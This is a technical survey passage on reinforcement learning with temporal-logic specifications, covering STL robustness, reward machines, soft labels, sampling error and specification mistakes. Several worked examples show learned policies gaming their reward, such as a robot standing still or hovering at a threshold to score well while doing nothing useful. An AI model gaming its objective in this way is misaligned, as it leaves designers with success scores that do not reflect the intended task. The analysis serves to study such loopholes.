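*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) poses two problems for an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. The first is to find the policy that maximizes Pr(s ⊨ φ), the probability that trajectory s satisfies the STL formula φ. The second is to find the policy that maximizes E[r(s, φ)], the expected robustness of s with respect to φ.

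They argue for the second problem partly because some formulas can't be satisfied. If every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, even a policy that does nothing solves the first problem. The second problem still has a useful answer. Suppose the robot on a line can move only one unit per second, which is too slow for its deadlines. Standing still has a robustness of −3. The best policy moves to 1.5 and then to −1.5, for a robustness of −1.5.

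However, a designer doesn't always want the robot to come as close as possible to satisfying the whole formula. Suppose the robot must reach x ≥ 7 and always keep |x| ≤ 6. Stopping at 6 stays within the safety limit but has a robustness of −1. Going to 6.5 violates both requirements by 0.5, so it has a higher robustness of −0.5. A designer who would rather miss the goal than break the safety limit has to specify that priority separately.

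Jones and colleagues also give conditions under which, for "eventually" formulas, the policy with the highest expected robustness is supposed to have the highest satisfaction probability too. The main condition is that states closer to the target set, or deeper inside it, tend to have higher robustness. But the proof holds the average margin and shortfall fixed while p changes, and switching policies normally changes all three. Suppose the robot starts half a unit from a small target region, which it can always enter with a margin of 0.1. A larger region lies further away, and the robot has time to try only one of them. It reaches the middle of the larger region, with a margin of 1.5, in 60% of attempts. This example can meet the stated conditions, and its numbers are the same as those for the bold and cautious policies, so the policy with the higher expected robustness still has the lower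 satisfaction probability.

In their experiments, training on robustness did at least as well as training on satisfaction on both measures. On a simple reaching task, both policies satisfied the formula in all 500 test runs. On a task that required visiting a blue and a green region every four time units, the policy trained on robustness always satisfied the formula after 1,200 episodes, while the policy trained on satisfaction never did. Aksaray and colleagues found a similar pattern a year later. On their reaching task, both policies succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, but average robustness was 1.50 for the policy trained on robustness and 0.52 for the one trained on satisfaction.

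These results concern how fast a policy learns. Jones and colleagues point out that, with unlimited training, a policy that maximizes satisfaction probability satisfies the formula at least as often as any other. Robustness did better on the harder task because it gave credit for near misses, so it can be a good training signal even where it is the wrong final objective.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai choose satisfaction probability as the objective for random environments. They argue that expected robustness may favour a policy that does very well on a few trajectories but often violates the formula on the rest.

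### The choice of units

Expected robustness also depends on the units in the formula. Multiplying every inequality by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but rescaling only one inequality can reverse the ranking.

Suppose the robot must reach x ≥ 3 metres and never exceed 2 metres per second. The slow policy always reaches 3.1 metres at a top speed of 1. The fast policy always reaches 4 metres, but its top speed is 1.5 in 60% of runs and 2.2 in the other 40%. Robustness is the smaller of the position and speed margins, so writing the position in centimetres changes the scores as follows:

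| Policy | Satisfies the formula | Expected robustness, position in metres | Expected robustness, position in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Fast | 60% | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With position in metres, the slow policy's position margin of 0.1 is smaller than its speed margin of 1, so it determines the score. In centimetres the position margin is 10, so the speed margin determines the score instead. The fast policy scores higher in metres and the slow one in centimetres, although the requirement is the same. Satisfaction probability doesn't depend on units.

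The obvious remedy is to convert every margin to a common scale. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, criticize earlier methods for leaving margins unscaled, and give every proposition a value between 0 and 1. For a pole on a cart, "balanced" has the value (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, which is 1 when the pole is upright and 0 when it leans by 0.209 radians or more. The designer still has to decide what earns a value of 1. If 1 meant reaching 4 metres in one formula and 10 metres in another, the ranking could change just as it did with the units.

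### Soft labels and differentiable simulation

A designer can also value a margin by how likely the run would be to satisfy the formula if the measurements were slightly wrong. Suppose an error drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 shifts the robustness of each run. The cautious policy, with its margin of 0.1, then satisfies the formula 60% of the time. The bold policy also scores 60%, because the error is too small to change any of its successes or failures. If errors never exceed 0.1, the cautious policy always succeeds, while the bold policy still scores 60%. The designer has to choose the size of the error, but can base it on measurements from the robot.

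Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, build this idea into the automaton. If a proposition is true when g(s) > 0, they replace the true-or-false label by a probability,

Pr(true) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))).

For the predicate x ≥ 3, g is x − 3, so the probability is 0.475 at x = 2.9 and 0.82 at x = 4.5. Multiplying the predicates' probabilities gives the probability of each full label. The automaton then has a probability for each state instead of a single current state. If the robot's first reading is 2.9, the automaton is in "a reached" with probability 0.475 and in "nothing reached" with probability 0.525, ignoring the hazard. The reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. The jumps of an LDBA become probabilities in the same way.

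The reward now changes smoothly with the robot's position. A differentiable simulator can also compute how each action affects every later position, so training can follow the reward's gradient instead of estimating it from random variations. In one example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second must stop in a parking area 10 to 20 metres ahead. It succeeds if it brakes at 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared. If the car brakes more weakly, the reward rises so gradually towards this range that gradient estimates from random variations can have the wrong sign.

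Soft labels can also reward a robot for doing nothing. At x = 0, the formula gives x ≥ 3 a probability of 4.7%, and each new reading moves that share of the remaining probability to "a reached". After 15 readings, "a reached" has a probability of about 52%, although the robot hasn't moved.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin give a bound on the difference between the returns with soft and ordinary labels. If the formula has n propositions and each soft label is right with probability p, the difference is supposed to be less than

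1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(1 − p)ⁿ),

where β is the discount factor in accepting states. The motionless robot breaks this bound. For the formula F(x ≥ 3) with β = 0.99, the bound is 0.83. The ordinary return is 0, but the soft return is about 0.998 if the discount factor γ in other states is 0.9999. The proof discounts every step by β, while the method discounts non-accepting steps by the larger γ, so a slow build-up of false credit costs almost nothing.

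The remedy is to make the probability exactly 0 or 1 far from the threshold, which they note is necessary for correctness. They measured lengths in centimetres, so most of the rise in probability happens within about 10 centimetres. At 300 centimetres from the threshold, the probability is so small that a computer typically rounds it to 0. This removes the false credit, but it also removes the gradient. The choice of units therefore also determines how far from the threshold the learner gets any guidance.

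They tested the method on a cart with a pole and three simulated legged robots, with five training runs each. On the cart, the two algorithms that used gradients from the simulator reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of two standard algorithms that didn't use these gradients, SAC had learned nothing useful in any run after 100 million steps, and PPO failed in one of five. On a four-legged robot, the gradient-based algorithms again quickly learned near-optimal policies, while the standard ones reached only mediocre ones.

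Two further comparisons show that soft labels helped only in combination with a differentiable simulator. With ordinary labels, the gradient-based algorithms mostly did worse than the standard algorithms, and the standard algorithms did no better when given soft labels. The reported scores are soft returns, which Bozkurt, Belta and Lin use as a stand-in for satisfaction probability instead of measuring it.

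### Margins as events and as running scores

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* keeps the reward machine's state definite and triggers its transitions with events that occur when the robustness of a short STL formula passes a threshold. If the threshold for x ≥ 3 is 0.5, the machine advances only when the robot reaches x = 3.5. The designer can require a margin this way without rewarding the robot for exceeding it. If the threshold is applied to the whole formula, a value of 0 favours the cautious policy, which meets it every time, while a value of 0.5 favours the bold policy, which meets it 60% of the time, because the cautious policy never does.

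The machine's rewards are still the designer's choice. In one experiment, a cart had to balance its pole while it visited region A on the left and then stayed in region B on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some of the ten training runs settled near A with a total of about 800. The team then added a second machine, which ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps:

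F_[100,200] G_[0,300](x < 0).

All ten runs then reached about 3,000. In this experiment, STL mainly described a bad habit that the hand-set rewards had encouraged. In a driving simulator, changing the penalty for leaving the right-hand lane changed how often the car satisfied the formula about that lane, so the balance between requirements also depended on the penalty.

Adalat and Belardinelli instead have the monitor give a graded reward at every step. Their monitor keeps the running maxima and minima of the robustness calculation in registers, but its values lie between 0 and 1, so negation subtracts a value from 1 instead of reversing its sign. Once the agent violates a safety formula, the reward is zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run, so good progress elsewhere can't make up for the violation. The number of monitor states and transitions grows linearly with the size of the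 formula, whereas an automaton can grow double-exponentially.

The drawback of this small size is that, in their definition, the policy observes the monitor's state but not its registers, and the labels don't affect how the monitor changes state. For the robot on a line, the registers record whether it has reached 3. Without them, the policy has the original problem at x = 0, where it has no basis for choosing a direction.

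They compared the graded monitor with a true-or-false monitor and with hand-written rewards in 12 environments. The score is average task completion over training. Five of the results were:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
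| Bipedal Walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

Training with the graded monitor led to higher task completion than training with the true-or-false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by only a point or two, and lower task completion than training with the hand-written reward in nine. However, task completion is also a graded measure. For the cart with a pole, it is the average of "balanced" and "reached the goal", the same two quantities the monitor uses to compute its reward. The experiment therefore shows that training on graded scores raises graded scores, but not how often the policies satisfied their formulas.

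### A reward machine with clocks

A reward machine with STL events can react to timed conditions, such as a cart staying on the left for 300 steps, but a separate monitor does the timing and the designer has to draw up the machine by hand. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai instead derive the machine from the formula and give it clocks of its own. Their method covers all of STL. It first translates the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton. "Timed" means that it has a clock, which transitions can test and reset. "Alternating" means that it can branch in two ways:

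- At an "or" branch, at least one of the continuations has to accept. The agent chooses which one to follow, as it does with the jumps of an LDBA.
- At an "and" branch, the automaton splits into copies, and every copy has to accept.

Their example requires that, from some moment on, whenever the robot leaves the region from 3 to 5, it returns within one time unit. The automaton has five states, called here "waiting", "committed", "timer running", "kept" and "missed". The agent decides when to move from "waiting" to "committed". If the robot then leaves the region, the automaton splits into two copies. One stays in "committed" to watch for later departures. The other starts a timer at zero, then moves to "kept" if the robot returns in time and to "missed" if it doesn't. The accepting states are "committed" and "kept".

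Several deadlines can be pending at once, so the machine keeps a memory list. Each entry has a clock reading and a probability for each automaton state. When the automaton splits, the copies share the probability equally, and the machine adds an entry only if the clock restarts. The policy observes the list together with the environment's state, so it tracks the pending deadlines without storing every past position.

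The labels are soft here as well. In the example, the probability that the robot is inside the region is 0.5 plus its distance from the nearest boundary, counted as negative outside and cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose all the probability is in "committed" and the next reading is x = 3.1:

1. The robot is 0.1 inside the boundary, so the probability that it is inside is 0.6. This share stays in "committed".
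2. The other 0.4 counts as having left the region, so the automaton splits it in two. One half, 0.2, returns to "committed", which now has 0.8.
3. The remaining 0.2 goes to "timer running" in a new entry with its clock at 0.
4. The reward is 0.1 times the total probability of the accepting states, or 0.08.

The next two readings are 5.0, after 0.9 time units, and 3.8, after another 0.3. Adding up the entries in the list gives these totals:

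| Position | Committed | Timer running | Kept | Missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the last reading, the first timer has reached 1.2, so its remaining 0.1 goes to "missed". All three positions are inside the region or on its boundary, so the robot never left it, but it has permanently lost a tenth of its future reward because it came close to the edge. This pushes the policy towards larger margins, but can also make the return understate how often the policy satisfies the formula.

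### What the return guarantees

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai state that if a policy's expected return is exactly 1, the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Their reward follows the scheme with two discount factors, in which an accepting state gives a small reward r and every step elsewhere slightly lowers the return. A return of 1 therefore requires an accepting state at every step. The robot on a line can't achieve this, because it has to travel before it completes its task. With r = 0.01, nine steps of travel reduce the best return to about 0.999, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the policy always succeeds.

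Ideally, a return below 1 would be a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Averaging over the copies prevents this because success in one copy can make up for failure in another, even though an "and" branch requires every copy to accept. Suppose the formula is φ₁ ∧ φ₂, so that each requirement gets half the probability, and r is very small. A policy that always satisfies φ₁ and never φ₂ earns about 0.5, while a policy that satisfies both requirements in 40% of runs and neither in the rest earns about 0.4. The learner would therefore choose the first policy, even though it never satisfies the formula.

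The experiments also departed from the theory by using a single discount factor of 0.99 for all states. As with the sprinting robot, a risky policy can then earn more than a reliable one. A policy that always finishes after 100 steps earns 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, while one that finishes after 10 steps in 60% of runs earns about 0.54 on average.

### Results on the robot's task

These gaps don't invalidate the experimental results, because Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai measured satisfaction directly. They used five simulated environments: a cart with a pole (CartPole), three robot arms (Reacher, Pusher and Fetch) and a robotic hand (Adroit). In each, they rescaled one horizontal position x so that the same formulas applied. The partial formula is the familiar task of reaching 3, then −3, and always staying within 6 of zero. The full formula adds a deadline, which requires the robot to return to between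 −2 and 2 within 30 steps of any visit to either side:

G((x ≥ 3 ∨ x ≤ −3) → F_[0,30](|x| < 2)).

Each method had five training runs of 400,000 steps, with episodes of up to 500 steps. The two alternatives had no reward machine. One gave the policy the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and the other used a recurrent network, which learns what to keep in memory. Both received the robustness of the trajectory so far as a reward at every step.

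On the partial formula, the reward machine soon reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the alternatives everywhere except in Fetch, where they were competitive. On the full formula, the alternatives did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible rate. This is good evidence that the complete method can learn tasks with deadlines, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the memory list, because the alternatives also had a different reward. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin themselves warn that adding up robustness scores from unfinished trajectories can give the learner the wrong objective. Training a recurrent network on the machine's reward would have separated the effect of the memory list from that of the reward.

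The paper gives these results only as curves. It smooths them with a filter that takes the highest of several neighbouring values, which makes the curves look better than typical evaluations. It also counts negative robustness as zero, so a near miss and a complete failure look the same. The printed definition of robustness takes the maximum for "and", where the standard definition takes the minimum.

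The team also trained a version of the machine with ordinary true-or-false labels. Its satisfaction rate was generally about the same as that of the version with soft labels, but its robustness was usually lower. The form of the soft labels in these experiments suggests why. The probability of advancing towards the goal at each step was 0 up to the threshold at x = 3, 0.5 at 3.5 and 1 at 4. A robot at 2.9 therefore got no more credit than with ordinary labels, so the soft labels gave it no extra help in finding the target, but a robot past the threshold had a reason to continue to 4. Near the hazard, the probability of failure began to rise at 5, one unit before the real limit. Together these labels favoured turning points between 4 and 5, where the robot has a margin of at least 1 on both sides.

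## Where the discrete and continuous descriptions disagree

A wide margin also protects the robot against errors in the monitor. An automaton or STL monitor samples the robot's position only at discrete times, relies on labels that may be wrong, and may require moves that the robot's motors can't make. Even a perfect monitor checks only the written formula, which may differ from what the designer wanted.

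### Violations between samples

Suppose the robot on a line has a top speed of 2 and the monitor reads its position every 0.2 seconds. If two successive readings are both 5.9, the robot may have gone to 6.1 and back in between. Every recorded position would then satisfy |x| ≤ 6 even though the robot entered the hazard. A margin above 0.2 at every sample rules this out, because every moment is within 0.1 seconds of a sample and the robot can move at most 0.2 in that time.

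Sampling causes the opposite error with "eventually". The robot may have reached 3.1 between two successive readings of 2.9, in which case the continuous trajectory satisfies F(x ≥ 3) but the sampled one doesn't. The samples can also miss a time interval entirely. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, point out that G_[1,2] p is true of every signal if no sample falls between seconds 1 and 2, since no reading can contradict it. By the same reasoning, F_[1,2] p is then false of every signal.

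They prove a condition under which checking the samples is enough. It covers formulas with real-time intervals, as long as no interval is a single instant. Let Δ be the longest gap between samples, and let E(s) be a limit on how far the signal can move in time s. For the robot, E(s) = 2s. Once "not" applies only to basic propositions, the check has three steps:

1. Tighten the time limits. Each interval attached to "eventually" or "until" loses Δ at both ends, and each interval attached to "always" gains Δ at both ends.
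2. Compute the robustness of the tightened formula from the samples.
3. If the result is greater than E(Δ), the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

With Δ = 0.2, the robot's formula becomes

F_[0.2,1.8](x ≥ 3 ∧ F_[0.2,2.8](x ≤ −3)) ∧ G_[0,5.2](|x| ≤ 6),

and its robustness must exceed 0.4. This is twice the margin that the hazard alone requires, because the proof extends each reading over a full gap on either side instead of half a gap. The six samples in the earlier table are too far apart for this test, since removing a second from both ends of [0, 2] leaves a single instant.

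A robot with a top speed of 2 can't pass the test at any sampling rate, because it needs the full three seconds to get from 3 to −3, which leaves no margin. With a top speed of 3, the required margin rises to 0.6, but the robot can achieve it because getting from 3.6 to −3.6 takes 2.4 seconds and the tightened formula allows 2.8.

In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, the signal sin t + sin 2t has to fall to −1 or below between π and 2π seconds after any moment when it is at least 1.5. The signal changes by at most 3 per second, so with samples 0.2 seconds apart, the test requires a robustness above 0.6. The computed robustness is 0.743, so the continuous signal satisfies the formula. In another example, the signal includes noise of up to 0.1, so two values can differ by an extra 0.2 however close together they are. Faster sampling can't remove that part of the required robustness. If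 a signal fails the test, the result is inconclusive, and the designer can try sampling more often.

*Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) builds the margin into the labels instead. If a controller satisfies the formula on the sampled system with suitably tightened labels, it also satisfies the original formula in continuous time. With a margin of 0.2, the label a would require x ≥ 3.2 and the hazard would begin at 5.8. The monitor can also sample more often than the policy acts without requiring a new policy, because a controller that holds each action for N samples behaves exactly like one that samples N times less often.

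### The meaning of "next"

In LTL, the operator X means "at the next step", so the moment it refers to depends on the control rate. For example, the formula F(a ∧ XXX b) requires the robot to be on the right at some step and on the left exactly three steps later, which means traveling 6 units. At one step per second and a top speed of 2 units per second, the robot has just enough time. At five steps per second, the same robot has only 0.6 seconds and can cover at most 1.2 units, so it cannot satisfy the formula.

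The lap formula for the boat race, G(up → X(¬up U right)), has a similar weakness because it assumes that the boat leaves the "up" tile within one step. Suppose a faster controller takes several steps to cross the tile, and "up" is true at each of them. The boat then violates the formula at its second step on the tile, however well it sails. The formula

G(up → up U (¬up U right))

allows any number of steps on the tile. It also avoids X, and LTL formulas without X keep the same verdict if the only change is that some labels repeat. A designer who needs exact timing can use STL, whose intervals are in seconds.

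The discount factor also needs a correction when the step rate changes. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten seconds away keeps 35% of its value at one step per second but 0.5% at five steps per second. Raising γ to 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.979 at the faster rate restores the 35%.

### Wrong labels

If every measured position is within 0.1 of the true one, the robot's robustness score is off by at most 0.1. Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, prove more generally that STL robustness changes by at most a constant times the largest deviation of the signal. The constant is 1 for the robot's inequalities.

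They also study disturbances whose effects build up over time, and define resilience as the largest disturbance under which the system still satisfies its formula. Suppose an unmeasured drift pushes the robot in the earlier table away from its planned positions. The visit to the right has a margin of 0.5 after two seconds, so it can withstand a drift of up to 0.25 per second. The visit to the left has a larger margin, 1, but the drift has five seconds to build up, so it can withstand only 0.2 per second. The requirement with the smallest margin is therefore not always the first to fail.

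An automaton reacts to small errors more abruptly than a continuous policy does. If the robot is at 2.95 and the sensor reads 3.05, the automaton moves to "a reached" and can't move back. The policy then sends the robot left, so it never reaches the region on the right. The risk from false alarms also grows over time. If a detector wrongly reports the hazard at 1% of steps, independently, the automaton has a 63% chance of being in "failed" after 100 steps, even if the robot has stayed near zero.

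Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, study agents that receive correct rewards during training but have to rely on a fallible detector afterwards. In their example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, and at one cell with pyrite it estimates a 60% chance of gold. They compare three ways of tracking the state of the reward machine:

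- **Use the detector's best guess.** The robot counts the pyrite as gold because 60% is more than half. The machine then stays in the wrong state until the robot reaches the depot.
- **Update a probability for each machine state.** This method treats every reading as independent evidence. If the robot digs in the same cell five times, the estimated chance that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, although each dig produces the same worthless rock.
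- **Predict the machine state from the whole history.** A trained model can learn that repeated digs in one cell share the same error, and keep the estimate at 60%.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin also treat readings as independent when they compute soft labels, so a motionless robot at x = 0 kept gaining credit for reaching x ≥ 3.

Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector doesn't change which policy is best, though it can make that policy easier to learn. They also show that when the robot can't observe everything relevant, only direct prediction is guaranteed to give the right probabilities, even if every method has an ideal detector. But to train such a predictor, someone has to supply examples with the correct machine states.

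### Learning the machine and the labels

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, first uses Bayes' rule to turn sensor readings into probabilities. This step matters most for rare events. Suppose an event happens at 2% of steps, and a sensor detects it 90% of the time but also gives a false alarm at 5% of the other steps. When the sensor reports the event, the chance that it happened is only about 27%.

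A logic-learning program, ILASP, then searches for a machine that correctly sorts past runs into successes, failures and unfinished attempts. It minimizes the total length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each run the machine gets wrong, and it prioritizes runs with reliable labels. A rule of length 3 is worth adding only if it removes penalties totaling more than 3, so a single doubtful reading is unlikely to change the machine. If a new run probably contradicts the current machine, the program learns a new machine.

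Parac and colleagues tested neural policies in environments with discrete and continuous states and several levels of noise. Prob-IRM did about as well as methods with hand-written machines and better than a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. This suggests that a designer needn't write the machine by hand, but the method still needs named events, a sensor for each, and reasonable estimates of the sensors' error rates for Bayes' rule.

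*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* removes the separate labelling function by putting formulas over the raw observations on the machine's transitions. The robot's machine could then move to "a reached" when x ≥ 3. In the experiments, this approach matched existing reward-machine methods. It works well when the observations are positions or speeds, but nobody can write a short formula over pixels that recognizes a pedestrian.

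For images, a network can learn the labels. In earlier neural reward machines, the designer supplied the machine and the network learned only the labels. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* learns both from observations and rewards. At each step, a network assigns a probability pⱼ to each symbol j. If q is the list of probabilities for the machine's states, the update is

q_new = Σⱼ pⱼ (q Tⱼ),

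where the table Tⱼ holds the learned transition probabilities for symbol j. Another learned table turns q_new into a prediction of the reward. Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones and adjusts the network and both kinds of table together. A temperature setting can push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so that the result behaves more like an ordinary machine. The policy receives q along with the observation.

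The experiments used navigation tasks with five symbols, and the agent saw either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 colour image. Over five training runs per task, the method generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. Its advantage was largest when the task included items to avoid, probably because each violation gave immediate, clear feedback. Allowing 30 machine states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the experimenters gave the method the correct number of symbols, which a designer often wouldn't know.

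Learning everything from rewards also weakens the connection to the formula. If the network swaps two symbols and the machine swaps the matching transitions, the predicted rewards stay the same. Training therefore doesn't ensure that any learned symbol means "x ≥ 3". A designer can't write a new safety formula over these symbols without working out what they mean. The environment also has to supply correct rewards, so someone must already have a way to tell whether the task is complete.

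### Transitions the robot can't make

In the robot's automaton, a single transition can lead from "a reached" to "done", but the robot may need several steps to cover the six units in between. This difference is harmless when the automaton only tracks what the robot does, but it can cause trouble when a method plans on the automaton. For example, CyclER lists a path on which the agent visits three coloured regions at once, which is impossible if the regions don't overlap. The extra path has little effect in CyclER, which gives no reward for a transition that never happens, but a planner that always chose the path with the fewest transitions would pick it.

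A less obvious problem is that two states with the same label can differ in whether the robot has too much momentum to avoid the hazard. Suppose the robot from the shield example, which can change its speed by at most 1 per step, starts at rest at x = −2. It can reach x ≥ 3 in three steps with speeds 1, 2 and 2, which take it to 3, or with speeds 1, 2 and 3, which take it to 4. The label a is true at both positions, and both routes earn the same reward for the first leg. From 3 with speed 2, the robot can stop at 4 and turn back. From 4 with speed 3, as in the shield example, it can no longer avoid the hazard.

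Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, describe such limits geometrically. In their coin game, an agent moves along a line with a top speed of 1, and five coins appear at different places and times. The agent can get from a coin at place y and time t to one at y′ and t′ only if

|y′ − y| ≤ t′ − t.

This relation orders some pairs of coins and leaves others unconnected. With the positions and times in the example, no route collects more than two coins. A formula that requires three is logically consistent, but the agent can never satisfy it. By the same check, the robot on a line needs a top speed of at least 2 to return from 3 to −3 within three seconds.

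Curry and Speranzon show that most STL formulas divide space and time into pieces, which may have different dimensions. They then looked for similar structure inside a neural policy they had trained with robustness as the reward. The policy had to enter a green square between steps 92 and 165 of an episode. They collected 48,500 internal vectors from 250 test runs, of which about 7,600 were distinct. The vectors formed an hourglass, which Curry and Speranzon interpret as a sign that the agent must pass through a pinch point to succeed. The evidence is preliminary. The square looked different while the time window was open, and this change alone could separate the two halves of the hourglass. The method may help find bottlenecks, but it doesn't repair a formula that requires an impossible move.

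### Refining the specification automatically

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, propose a repair for subgoals that lead the agent into trouble. Their system, AutoSpec, starts with a task that consists of reaching regions in order while avoiding others. It represents the task as a graph in which each edge is one leg, and trains a policy for each leg. If a leg succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec collects sample runs and tries these changes in turn:

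1. Shrink the target to the part that successful runs reached, or enlarge the forbidden region around places where runs failed.
2. Add a waypoint near the middle of successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to the side from which runs tend to succeed.
4. Add a route through another region that already leads to the target.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. For the robot with momentum, the third change could prevent the second leg from starting at position 4 with speed 3. The first leg would then have to end in a state from which the robot can still turn back.

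They tested the changes separately in a simulated building with several rooms. The table gives the approximate probability of satisfying the specification.

| Problem | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target includes a blocked room | Shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route has a dangerous passage | Enlarge the forbidden region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
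| Some starting positions can't lead to the goal | Restrict the starting region | 40% | 80% |

In larger buildings with 100 rooms and random layouts, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%. Average computing time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

If the robot can't choose where it starts, restricting the starting region leaves the original failures in place, and the 80% figure describes only favourable starts. The proof also works in only one direction, so a refined specification can forbid good trajectories along with bad ones, and in principle all trajectories. For example, AutoSpec encloses failed positions in a convex shape, which may also contain a safe path between them.

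AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. In the 100-room task, a training algorithm that spread its exploration over all legs at once never succeeded on several of them, so AutoSpec had nothing to refine. An impossible leg would also never succeed, so the failures alone don't show whether the agent needs more practice or can't do what the designer has asked.

### Errors in the formula itself

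When a trained robot does something unwanted, the designer can check whether its true continuous trajectory satisfies the formula. If the trajectory violates the formula, the error is in the translation (the labels, the sampling or the reward) or in the training. If the trajectory satisfies it, the formula needs changing.

By this test, the blocked room in AutoSpec's experiments is a translation error. A trained policy reached its target region and got stuck there, but a run that never completes the remaining legs violates the full specification. The reward covered one leg without accounting for the next. The boat that shuttled over one tile is a similar case, because its path violates a correct lap formula.

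Errors in the formula can be as small as a missing pair of brackets. In an example by Manganaris and colleagues, an office robot must never visit the conference room while it is busy. If C means that the robot is in the room, the printed formula is

G busy → ¬C.

By the usual convention, G applies only to "busy", so the formula restricts the robot only if the room is busy forever, and then only at the first step. If the room is ever free, the robot may enter at any time. The intended formula is G(busy → ¬C).

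An "if… then" requirement is vacuously satisfied when its "if" part is false. Tabuada's *A Science of CPS Robustness* identifies this as a general weakness of specifications of the form "assumption → guarantee". Once the assumption fails, even slightly, the formula no longer requires anything. For example, if a robot must keep |x| ≤ 6 as long as the wind always stays below 10, a single gust of 10.1 means the limit no longer applies for the whole run. Tabuada proposes changing the logic so that a small violation of the assumption permits only a small violation of the guarantee.

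Ordinary robustness doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Take the requirement that whenever the robot reaches the right, it must reach the left within three seconds:

G(x ≥ 3 → F_[0,3](x ≤ −3)).

A robot that stands still at 0 satisfies this formula with robustness 3, its distance from the condition that would require it to act. A robot that travels between 4.5 and −4.5 scores at most 1.5, so maximizing robustness favors standing still. The designer can detect this by replacing the "then" part with "false" and checking the run again. If the run still satisfies the formula, the robot never had to respond. The usual fix is to add F(x ≥ 3), which requires the robot to make the trip at least once.

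Formulas that count visits have a different loophole. The formula F(a ∧ F(¬a ∧ F a)) requires the robot to reach the right, leave and return. The robot can satisfy it by moving from 3.01 to 2.99 and back. With a noisy sensor, the robot can appear to do so while standing still at 3. Two thresholds close the loophole. If a visit begins at 3.5 and ends only below 2.5, the robot has to move at least one unit each way, and sensor errors of less than half a unit can't create a visit while it stands still at 3.

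Vacuous satisfaction and hovering at an edge both follow from the definitions, but no one seems to have published measurements of how often either occurs in trained policies. Both count as success, so a reader can't detect them from a success rate alone.

A formula can also leave out a goal that the designer took for granted. F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬h sets no limit on time or energy, so even the robot that moves by coin toss satisfies it with probability 1. A shield wouldn't help, because it would enforce the same formula. AutoSpec wouldn't reliably help either, because it looks for legs that fail, and here every leg eventually succeeds. The designer may notice the omission only after watching the robot wander, and has to add a deadline or a second reward for speed.

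## Temporal-logic specifications for language agents

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing text. It may call software tools, such as a function that issues a refund, or choose a robot's next skill from a list. Its trajectory is a sequence of separate calls and results, so no tool action falls between two samples. Most sessions end, so a monitor can check an "eventually" requirement when the agent tries to finish.

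The labelling function, however, becomes harder to write. A log of tool calls shows whether the agent issued a refund, but a person or a program has to read the conversation to decide whether the user has consented. Robustness is little help here, because there is no numeric distance between a reply such as "I suppose so" and consent.

### From instructions to formulas

Take the instruction "Don't issue a refund before a manager approves it". Let r mean that the agent issues a refund and m that a manager approves. Two translations are plausible:

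- ¬r U m: there is no refund until a manager approves, and a manager does approve at some point.
- ¬r W m: there is no refund until a manager approves, but a manager may never approve. W is the "weak until" operator, and φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ Gφ.

If the customer accepts a replacement instead and the session ends with no refund and no approval, the trajectory satisfies the second formula but violates the first. An agent required to satisfy the first formula would have to seek approval for a refund the customer no longer wants.

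Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, use both readings. They use U to translate "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", but W for a similar instruction about a bedside table and a bookshelf. The pie formula also refers to a freezer instead of a fridge. This is a grounding error, meaning that a proposition is wrong even though the operators may be right.

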